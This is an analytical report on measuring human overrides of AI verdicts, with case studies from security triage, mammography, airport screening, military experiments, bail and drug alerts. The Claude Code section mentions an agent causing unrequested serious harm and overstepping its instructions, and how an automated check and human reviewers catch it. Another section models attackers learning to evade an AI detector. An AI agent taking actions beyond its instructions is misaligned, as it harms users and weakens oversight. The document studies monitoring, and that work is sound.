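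They also conclude that the best amount of human review lies somewhere between none and all, but their equations do not support this. Detection and false alarms both change linearly with the share reviewed, so with fixed costs per miss, false alarm and review, the best choice is either no review or as much as possible. An intermediate amount could be best only if the model included something it leaves out, such as analysts becoming less accurate as their workload grows.

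For a team that cannot act automatically on every flag, having a second analyst review the rejected flags is a more practical way to reduce misses. The analyst in the invented example rejects 409.5 flags a day, of which 13.5, or about one in 30, are real threats. A second analyst could review them all in 6.8 hours. People tend to find the same threats difficult, so the second analyst might recognise only a third of those missed, but the team would still catch 4.5 more threats a day.

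### Moving the AI's threshold

The team can also reduce misses by having the AI flag more items. Under the equal-spread model from signal detection theory, an AI with a d′ of 2.93 catches about 98% of threats if it falsely flags 20% of harmless items, but it then raises 2,078 flags a day instead of 585. In the table, the analyst's confirm rate stays at 85% and the review time at 60 seconds per flag.

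| AI's false alarm rate | Threats the AI flags | Flags per day | Team's miss rate | Review time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.6 | 172 | 38.3% | 2.9 hours | 98% |
| 5% | 90.0 | 585 | 23.5% | 9.75 hours | 94% |
| 20% | 98.1 | 2,078 | 16.6% | 34.6 hours | 79% |
| 50% | 99.8 | 5,050 | 15.1% | 84.2 hours | 50% |

With false alarms on 20% of the harmless items, the team misses fewer threats than the unaided analyst (16.6% against 20%) and still saves 79% of the review time. Misses rise fastest over the last few points of time saved. Raising the time saved from 94% to 98% saves seven more hours a day and misses about 15 more threats. Accepting false alarms on half of the harmless items takes almost 50 more hours than accepting them on 20%, and catches between one and two more threats. No threshold can bring the miss rate below 15%, because the analyst still rejects 15% of the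 flags on real threats.

Two assumptions make the calculation optimistic. If evidence from threats varies twice as much as evidence from harmless items, the AI catches 95% of threats at the new threshold rather than 98%, and the team misses 19%. The confirm rate may also fall, because the added flags contain the threats with the weakest evidence and analysts may start to ignore flags when only one in 21 is real, instead of one in six or seven. If the confirm rate drops below 78%, the team catches fewer threats than at the old threshold, despite spending 25 more hours on reviews.

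Testing with seeded threats would show how far the confirm rate falls. Until that is done, we can compare the three remedies under the example's assumptions, with 20 minutes of follow-up for every item an analyst calls a threat.

| Change | Extra threats found | Extra review time | Review time per extra threat | With follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look at rejected flags | 4.5 | 6.8 hours | 1.5 hours | 7.7 hours |
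| AI threshold at 20% false alarms | 6.9 | 24.9 hours | 3.6 hours | 18 hours |
| Check of all cleared items | 3.0 | 130.8 hours | 44 hours | 65 hours |

For the second look, we assume that the second analyst, like the first, upholds a fifth of the false flags. Checking every clearance is by far the least efficient option, because most of the time goes to items that the AI cleared with good reason. Lowering the threshold sends people the items that the AI would otherwise have cleared with the least confidence.

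### Breast screening with fewer readings

AI support saved much of the reading work in a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), without a measurable increase in missed cancers. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

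In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, an AI first gave each examination a risk score. Examinations with low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and those with high risk to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of examinations went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

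Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, a 44% reduction, from just over two readings per woman to about 1.15. The percentage of time saved would be smaller if radiologists spent longer on each examination when the AI had marked something.

To count misses, the researchers followed the women for two years and recorded *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening.

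| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (hit rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. To pass, AI-supported screening had to rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%, or a ratio of 1.20. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

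Passing does not mean that the AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1 and a difference as small as 82 cases against 93 could easily be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the results under the words "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 70 fewer to 28 more.

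The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. If the AI group had found its 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Sensitivity was also higher for invasive cancers, so the gain is less likely to consist only of harmless findings.

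The trial's design largely explains why misses did not rise. At least one radiologist read every examination, and the AI determined how many did. The trial saved time only by cutting second readings of images that were unlikely to show cancer. Radiologists may still have been less careful with low-risk images, but any such effect was too small to outweigh the benefits. The trial cannot separate the effect of sorting the images from that of marking suspicious areas, because the AI group had both.

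Other programmes had similar results, but they provide less evidence about misses. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection with AI rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark, where reading work fell by a third, and from 5.7 to 6.7 in a German study of 463,094 women. Finding more cancers does not by itself show how many remain undetected. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI with two other prospective trials but advises against using the pooled figure, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

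Few security teams could get the same saving by copying this design, because most of the saving came from dropping second readings. In the invented example, only one analyst looks at each item. Having two analysts check each of the 585 flagged items and one check each of the rest would take 176 hours a day, ten more than without AI.

### Attackers who learn what the AI clears

Unlike tumours, attackers can adapt to get a low risk score. They can try variations of an attack, see which ones provoke no response and use those again. A group of items that was low-risk when the evaluators tested the AI may therefore become the most dangerous one after deployment.

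If attackers learned enough to raise the share of threats that the hypothetical AI clears from 10% to 30%, the team's miss rate would rise from 23.5% to 40.5%, while the hours saved would not change. Testing with seeded threats based on older attacks would not reveal the increase. Neither would waiting for missed threats to surface later, as interval cancers do after screening, because a successful intruder may never be discovered. Adversaries may also exploit automatic responses, and Aljumaily and colleagues note that this would strengthen the case for human review in their model.

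MASAI's rule that someone looks at every item would limit the damage, but it takes a lot of staff time when a team has thousands of alerts. Random checks take less time and still offer a partial defence, because an attacker cannot learn which cleared items people will examine. With 300 random checks a day, each of the example's cleared items has about a 3% chance of human review. If an attacker needs to get 20 separate actions past the AI, there is a 48% chance that an auditor looks at one or more of them, and about a 40% chance that the attacker is caught if auditors recognise 80% of the threats they see.

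## Override rate: what it counts and why one number cannot separate good judgment from bad

An override is a final human decision that differs from the AI's verdict. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of AI verdicts, so it depends heavily on which verdicts are included. In the invented day's work, the analyst rejects 409.5 of the AI's 585 flags (396 false ones and 13.5 on real threats). Those rejections are 70% of the flags but only 4.1% of all 10,000 verdicts, because the AI also cleared 9,415 items that nobody looked at.

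To judge how people respond to an AI, evaluators should count only the verdicts that someone reviewed. The 4.1% override rate also counts unseen clearances as accepted, although the analyst had no chance to override them. A manager given that figure may think that the analysts almost always agree with the AI, while a manager given the 70% figure may think that they distrust it.

Even this rate changes with the AI's threshold. The table uses three of the earlier thresholds and assumes that the analyst rejects 80% of the false flags and 15% of the true ones at each.

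| AI's false alarm rate | Flags per day | Overrides per day | Share of flags overridden | Share of all verdicts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 172 | 90 | 53% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 585 | 409.5 | 70% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 2,078 | 1,599 | 77% | 16.0% |

The analyst behaves the same way in all three rows. Comparing override rates between two teams or two months therefore makes little sense unless the AI's threshold and the base rate were the same.

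Accepted verdicts are ambiguous too. If the logs contain only the final decision, readers can't tell whether the analyst agreed with the AI or gave in to it.

### Right and wrong overrides in the same rate

Every override either corrects a wrong verdict or overturns a correct one. The override rate is the sum of the two:

override rate = AI error rate × catch rate + AI correct rate × rate of overturning correct verdicts

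For the flags in the example, this is 84.6% × 80% + 15.4% × 15%, or 67.7% + 2.3% = 70%. The AI error rate is high here because it covers only flags, and 495 of the 585 are false.

The override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often people override its wrong verdicts, and how often they override its correct ones. An evaluator who has measured the AI's error rate still cannot work out the other two from the override rate alone. Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of items, and people review all its verdicts and override 5% of them. They may have corrected every error, or they may have overridden only correct verdicts.

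| Reviewer | Catch rate | Correct verdicts overturned | Overrides that are right | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides exactly the wrong verdicts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Is right in half of the overrides | 50% | 2.6% | 50% | 5% |
| Overrides one verdict in 20 at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |

The random reviewer overturns 5% of the AI's wrong verdicts (0.25% of all verdicts) and 5% of its correct ones (4.75% of all verdicts). The override rate is therefore 5%, the same as the perfect reviewer's, but the team makes almost twice as many errors as the AI alone.

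The share of overrides that are right is the *override accuracy*. Together with the override rate, it determines how much the review helps:

errors after review = AI error rate − override rate × (2 × override accuracy − 1)

Overriding therefore increases the share of correct decisions only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 396 of the 409.5 overrides are right, an accuracy of 96.7%. But the 13.5 wrong ones make up 57% of the team's 23.5 misses. An analyst who rejected flags at random would also be right 84.6% of the time, so the 96.7% is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems.

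Measuring override accuracy requires checking whether overridden items were real threats, which is easier than finding the threats among cleared items. In the example, a random sample of 300 rejected flags would contain about ten real threats, compared with 0.3 in a sample of 300 items the AI cleared. Flags the analyst upholds go to follow-up anyway, which reveals the false ones. Checking a sample of rejected flags is therefore enough to estimate both the confirm rate and the catch rate for flags.

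### Overriding a flag or a clearance

Rejecting an AI's flag risks a miss, while overriding its clearance risks a false alarm. *Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong verdict, and *under-reliance* means overturning a correct one. Both can cause misses or false alarms, depending on whether the AI's verdict was a flag or a clearance.

| AI's verdict | The item is | If the person accepts | If the person overrides |
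|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | a threat | Hit | Miss (under-reliance) |
| Flag | harmless | False alarm (over-reliance) | Correct rejection |
| Clearance | a threat | Miss (over-reliance) | Hit |
| Clearance | harmless | Correct rejection | False alarm (under-reliance) |

Over-reliance is usually measured as the share of wrong verdicts that people accept, which is 100% minus the catch rate. Under-reliance is the share of correct verdicts that they overturn. For the flags in the example, these rates are 20% and 15%.

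Override accuracy can differ greatly between flags and clearances, so it matters to report them separately. When the invented team also checks all the cleared items, as in the earlier calculation, it overrides 191 clearances. These overrides find three more threats and raise 188 more false alarms, so only 1.6% of them are right. Including them with the rejected flags lowers the overall override accuracy from 96.7% to 66%, even though the team now misses fewer threats.

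The value of an override also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. By rejecting flags, the analyst in the example avoids 396 false alarms and loses 13.5 threats, a ratio of about 29 to 1. If a miss does more than about 29 times as much harm as a false alarm, the organisation would do better to act on every flag, even before counting the analyst's time. In other settings, a false alarm can be the worse error. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

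### Airport screeners and the cry-wolf effect

Researchers who study alarms use different terms for the same behaviour. Huegli and colleagues, in their experiment on electronic devices in baggage, define *compliance* as the share of alarms after which the person reports a threat, and *reliance* as the share of images without an alarm that the person passes as harmless. Compliance is therefore 100% minus the override rate for flags, and reliance is 100% minus the override rate for clearances. High reliance in this sense is not necessarily over-reliance, because most clearances are correct.

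People who get many false alarms may start to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. Huegli and two colleagues (2020) studied it with 122 airport screeners, who searched X-ray images for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A simulated detector put red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether to accept each alarm. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) describes the three versions of the detector. One resembled the machines then in use, another had a stricter threshold, and the third represented a machine active for only a quarter of the bags.

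| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Alarms that were real | Alarms that screeners upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like machines in use | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 30% | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 30% | 32% |

Screeners' compliance with alarms followed the positive predictive value, not the detector's ability to tell explosives from harmless objects (d′). The first two detectors have the same d′, calculated here from hit and false alarm rates, but screeners upheld 28% of alarms from one and 48% from the other. Screeners complied about as often with a much less sensitive detector, which had a positive predictive value of 30%, as with one of the more sensitive detectors.

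In each case, the screeners upheld almost exactly as many alarms as were real. With the detector that resembled machines in use, they overrode 72% of the alarms, and 70% of the alarms were false. But they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like a harmless organic mass. They must also have upheld some false alarms for the totals to match so closely. A supervisor who compared only the two percentages would miss these errors and conclude that the screeners were nearly perfect.

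The screeners upheld true alarms more often than false ones. They also cleared most of the false alarms, so the team's false alarm rate was similar with all three detectors, although one detector raised four times as many false alarms as the others. Their hit rate for complete bombs, which trained screeners recognise well, was between 79% and 88%. Complying with only 28% of alarms can therefore be good judgment for one type of threat and dangerous for another.

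The effect could be worse at a real checkpoint. Explosives must have appeared in about 9% of the experiment's images for 30% of the alarms to be real. CASRA puts the share at 1–2% for checkpoints, including projected images and covert tests. At that base rate, only 4–8% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Newer machines raise fewer false alarms, but even with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, only about 14–25% of alarms would be real.

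### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

Screeners can rely too little on a detector's alarms and too much on its clearances at the same time. Huegli and colleagues analysed the results of 98 screeners in an experiment where all the bombs were inside electronic devices. About two thirds of the screeners had a detector. Some screeners saw the devices separately in trays, and others saw them inside packed bags, which made the task harder.

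| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms rejected | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms rejected | 87% | 92% |
| All alarms rejected | 75% | 82% |
| Override accuracy for alarms | 85% | 83% |
| Bombs without an alarm that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |

The rates for all alarms and the override accuracies follow from the detector's 12 true and 34 false alarms in each condition. When the task was harder, the share of true alarms that the screeners rejected rose by 12 percentage points, but override accuracy barely changed because most of the alarms they rejected were false in both conditions. An organisation that tracked only override accuracy would hardly notice that its screeners had begun to reject more than half of the true alarms.

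The detector alone found 75% of the bombs. The detector and screeners together found only about half when the devices were in trays and about 40% when they were in bags. Screeners missed most of the bombs that the detector had not marked. Trained screeners usually recognise a bomb by its components, but an electronic device often conceals them.

Among the 59 screeners who completed a questionnaire about their trust in the detector, the answers did not correlate significantly with either compliance or reliance. Surveying analysts about their trust in an AI is therefore a poor substitute for testing how they respond to its correct and wrong verdicts.

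### Acting on every alarm

One remedy for the cry-wolf effect is to prevent people from dismissing alarms. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018) reports two experiments with screeners from two international airports. The experiments compared screening without a detector, screening with a detector whose alarms people could dismiss, and screening in which every alarm automatically led to further inspection. Automatic inspection detected explosives best, with a slightly higher false alarm rate that the researchers considered acceptable in operation.

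How much a detector helped depended on the type of threat and the screener's experience. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, so the detector helped them only with bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year's experience got better at finding both.

In the invented example, acting on every flag would raise the team's hits from 76.5 to 90 and its false alarms from 99 to 495. The analyst would no longer spend 9.75 hours reviewing flags, but follow-up would grow from 58.5 to 195 hours. Overall, the team would spend about 127 more hours to catch 13.5 more threats, or 9.4 hours per extra threat. That is more than the 7.7 hours needed with a second look at rejected flags, but much less than the time needed when checking every clearance.

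Whether this is practical for an airport depends on the detector's false alarm rate. According to CASRA, sending 20% of bags to secondary search is impractical, but computer simulations suggest that checkpoints could inspect 5% without more staff. CASRA recommends automatic inspection, or a clear instruction to send every alarm to secondary search, whenever the positive predictive value is below 50%.

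Under such a rule, the override rate for alarms is zero by design. Staff are following the procedure, so the rate can't be used to judge whether they trust the detector too much. The override rate for images without an alarm is still useful, because screeners check those images and can send the bags to secondary search.

### Cadets who rarely followed wrong advice

Much of the debate about military AI concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Two recent military experiments found little sign that personnel simply defer to an AI, although the experiments measured different things.

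*What is Human in Judgment?* reports the experiment described at the start, in which participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets took part, 45% of those invited. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Each participant had either seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random.

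The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed to check it.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to a right answer on the AI's advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The researchers call the errors in the second row automation bias and those in the third algorithm aversion. Both percentages appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including trials where that error was impossible. If the advice was wrong on half of the trials, cadets switched to a wrong answer on about 8% of the trials with wrong advice, and the public on about 18%. The researchers' statistical model, which covers only trials with wrong advice, predicts similar rates of 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex,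 practice results and attitudes to AI.

With the same correction, the figures for algorithm aversion look implausible, because they would mean that both groups rejected about 90% of the AI's correct advice. The researchers probably counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer. Someone who was right from the start had no reason to switch, so would count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment is good evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but it does not show that either group was strongly averse to AI.

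The comparison also does not establish that military training caused the difference between the groups. The cadets were better at the task: they answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, against 52% for the public, and people who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice results did not remove the difference, but five practice questions measure ability only roughly. The three years between the surveys may also matter, because the cadets had more experience with AI.

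### Israeli personnel who preferred human intelligence

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as a survey experiment with simulated decisions. Participants used information from either the AI or human intelligence officers to decide whether to approve strikes.

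*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study that Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on human intelligence, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when they had more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

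The cadets, by contrast, changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI (6.5% of cases) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1%). The difference was not significant. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrasting results.

Misidentifying an aircraft on a screen harms no one, even in the story participants read, but approving a strike with high collateral damage means accepting that civilians may die. People may want a human source to share responsibility for that decision. The Israeli results support this explanation, because participants preferred human intelligence most strongly in the scenarios with high collateral damage.

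The amount of information people received affected how they responded to advice in both experiments. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. For Israeli personnel, details about the basis of a recommendation removed the preference for human intelligence. However, greater acceptance is an improvement only if the information helps people recognise good advice. In the West Point experiment, the description was unrelated to accuracy because the researchers made the advice from well-tested advisers wrong as often as the advice from those still being tested.

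The experiments also define success differently. Each aircraft had a correct identification, so the researchers could separate right from wrong overrides. The published summaries of the Israeli study compare how often people approved strikes recommended by human officers and by an AI, which measures preference rather than accuracy. Suppose people approve 80% of the officers' recommendations and 70% of the AI's, but only half of each deserve approval. They would be averse to the AI and still approve far too many of its recommendations. To distinguish caution from under-reliance, researchers would need scenarios with known answers and equally accurate advice from both sources.

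Other military research also casts doubt on the assumption that people defer to AI. The Australian Army Research Centre observed participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, rather than relying on surveys alone, and concluded that people may not always take the AI's information into account. If they ignore it entirely, they will override many correct verdicts and many wrong ones, and the override rate will depend mostly on how often the AI agrees with them.

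An AI can also have substantial influence even when people override it often. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who identify 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI that generates 50 a day. If commanders approved every target from the analysts but rejected half of the AI's, they would still approve about 9,000 of the AI's targets a year.

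## What a baseline override rate shows about a deployed system

A live override rate measures how often people still disagree with the AI after seeing its verdict. To find out how many disagreements the verdict removed, evaluators also need a baseline, which is how often the same people would have disagreed with the AI if they had judged the same kind of items unaided.

### Measuring natural disagreement

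A team can take the baseline by having analysts record their own verdict before they see the AI's. The log then records every change of mind and its direction. However, answering first changes how people use advice. In the experiment with imaginary aliens, it made people under time pressure follow less of the poor advice. A team that normally shows the AI's verdict immediately should therefore ask for a first answer only on a random sample of items, and take its live override rate from the rest.

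The other way is to run the AI silently, so that analysts don't see its verdicts. This leaves their work unchanged, but the baseline items have to resemble the live ones. Choosing at random which items show a verdict is safer than comparing one month with the next. When the AI auto-closes the items it clears, analysts can tell that it flagged whatever remains in the queue. The silent run therefore has to happen before auto-closing starts, or analysts have to receive a mix of flagged and cleared items.

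In the invented example, if the analyst's errors are independent of the AI's, the unaided analyst would reject 20% of the 90 true flags and 90% of the 495 false ones. That makes 463.5 of 585 flags, a natural disagreement rate of 79%. The live override rate is 70%, so seeing the flags leads the analyst to accept 54 more of them a day, of which 4.5 are threats and 49.5 are false alarms.

A live rate below the baseline shows that the AI influences the analyst, but not whether that influence helps. The 79% is also only a calculation. If people tend to wrongly flag the same harmless items as the AI, natural disagreement is below 79%, so a real team has to measure it.

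### Hidden and visible verdicts in breast screening

The German breast screening study mentioned earlier, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), used both methods. An AI assessed every woman's examination and tagged unsuspicious ones as "normal", but only radiologists who opened a special viewer saw the tags. Two radiologists read each examination, and if either found it suspicious, it went to a consensus conference.

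| | Tags hidden | Tags visible |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations tagged "normal" | 107,164 | 154,891 |
| Sent to a conference anyway | 5,454 (5.1%) | 8,032 (5.2%) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,162 (1.1%) | 1,905 (1.2%) |
| Cancers found | 25 (23 per 100,000) | 20 (13 per 100,000) |

The radiologists disputed the tags as often when they could see them as when they could not, so the override rate shows no sign of deference. Yet they found fewer cancers among these examinations when the tags were visible. There were only 45 cancers in total, so the difference could just about be due to chance. The groups also differed, because radiologists chose whether to use the viewer for each examination and may have preferred it for easy ones. In 59% of the examinations with AI, only one of the two radiologists used the viewer, which would weaken any effect of the tags. Even so, the figures show that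 overrides can stay at the baseline rate while fewer of them are right.

A second feature of the same software recorded the radiologist's judgment first. If a radiologist found nothing suspicious in an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious, an alarm prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 alarms and accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A log of final decisions alone would have recorded those 1,077 cases as agreement with the AI. This baseline covers only one kind of disagreement, because no alarm appeared when the radiologist was more suspicious than the AI.

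### Reading a low or a high rate

The table pairs each possible explanation of a low or high rate with further measurements that would support it.

| Rate | Possible explanation | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The AI is accurate | Random checks of accepted verdicts find few errors, and analysts catch seeded wrong verdicts |
| Low | Analysts defer to the AI | Analysts accept seeded wrong verdicts on items they judge correctly when unaided |
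| Low | Overriding takes too much effort | Overrides rise when a trial group can override with one click |
| Low | The cases are easy | The silent baseline is just as low, and overrides rise on harder types of case |
| High | The AI is weak | Its d′ is low, and most overrides are right |
| High | Threats are rare | Its d′ is good, but few of its flags are real, and most overrides are of flags |
| High | Analysts distrust the AI | They overturn more correct verdicts than the baseline predicts, even when the AI's confidence is high |
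| High | Analysts have information the AI lacks | Their overrides are right more often than random ones would be, especially in certain types of case |

A seeded wrong verdict is an item with a known answer and a deliberately false AI verdict. It measures the catch rate directly, but the verdict has to be plausible, or the test will be easier than the real work. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests similar "mystery shopping" with misleading information. It also tells organisations to log every override with its reason, which helps identify information that the AI lacks.

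Splitting the override rate by the AI's confidence takes little extra work, because the logs usually contain both. If the AI is right more often when it is more confident, attentive analysts should override its uncertain verdicts more often than its confident ones. A similar rate at every confidence level suggests that they defer to the AI or distrust it regardless of how confident it is.

Review time needs a baseline as well. Eisemann and colleagues report a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for untagged ones and 99 seconds for those with an alarm. The software could not time radiologists who worked without it, so it is unclear whether the "normal" tag made them read faster, perhaps carelessly, or whether those images were simply easier.

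### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs commands, so a rejected prompt is an override. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure alone cannot establish that, because most commands are probably harmless, as the post acknowledges, and a careful user would approve them too.

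Anthropic therefore tested people with seeded commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). The post also reports the overlap between the two, which is used to calculate the rest of the table.

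| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Adding a reviewer like these testers to the check would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain would be small because the testers caught few commands overall and tended to miss the same ones as the check.

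The share of testers who caught a dangerous command reportedly fell from about 17% when it appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the later group may also include more testers who approve everything quickly, because they may get through more prompts.

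Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of single commands, so they are evidently willing to disagree with the agent. But a plan contains many things a user might want to change, so a user who rejects a plan has not necessarily caught an error.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Claude Code, used the figures to justify making the automated check the default, and advertises the longer autonomous runs that this allows. The test also differed from normal use because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, which could have made them more careful or led them to assume that nothing could go wrong. An engineer protecting a company's live database might well catch more than 13.6%.

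The published test results also omit how many harmless commands the check blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of critical systems.

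In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The seeded commands are the best evidence that the 97% approval rate reflects poor review, although they cannot show exactly how poor that review is in daily work.

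### Judges who depart from a risk score

Courts offer a rare chance to compare overrides in a live system with what happened afterwards. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

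Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and verification bias leaves the same gap in security records. The researchers estimated that behaviour using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. If a judge releases almost everyone below a certain risk score, those defendants' behaviour shows the average risk of everyone below that score. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers extrapolated from less lenient ones. They then compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the estimated rate if the algorithm had chosen the same share to release. Holding the release rate constant separates skill from strictness, much as d′ separates sensitivity from the criterion.

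Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so override rates could not have shown which judges were better.

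The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

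These results depend on the extrapolation and on the assumption that judges were trying to prevent misconduct. The findings were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new crimes. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify which ones were good. A security team that measures override accuracy for each analyst will often have the same problem, and should not rank analysts on a few dozen checked overrides.

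### Doctors who dismiss drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with average override rates between 46% and 96%. In studies where experts reviewed the overrides, they judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

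The review includes two studies of intensive care at the same hospital, one from before the hospital replaced its own software with a commercial system and one from after.

| Type of alert | Overridden, 2009–2011 | Of these, appropriate | Overridden, 2016–2017 | Of these, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% | 94% | 84% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 56% | 84% | 92% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 74% | 27% | 97% | 88% |
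| Older patients | 87% | 57% | 2% | 14% |

Doctors overrode more kidney alerts under the new system, but far more of their overrides were appropriate. Inappropriate overrides fell from about 54 to 12 per 100 alerts. Many of the new alerts were clinically unimportant, so doctors had good reason to dismiss them. The opposite happened with alerts about older patients, partly because the later study counted only warnings that a drug was contraindicated. Doctors accepted nearly all of these warnings, and most of the few overrides were inappropriate.

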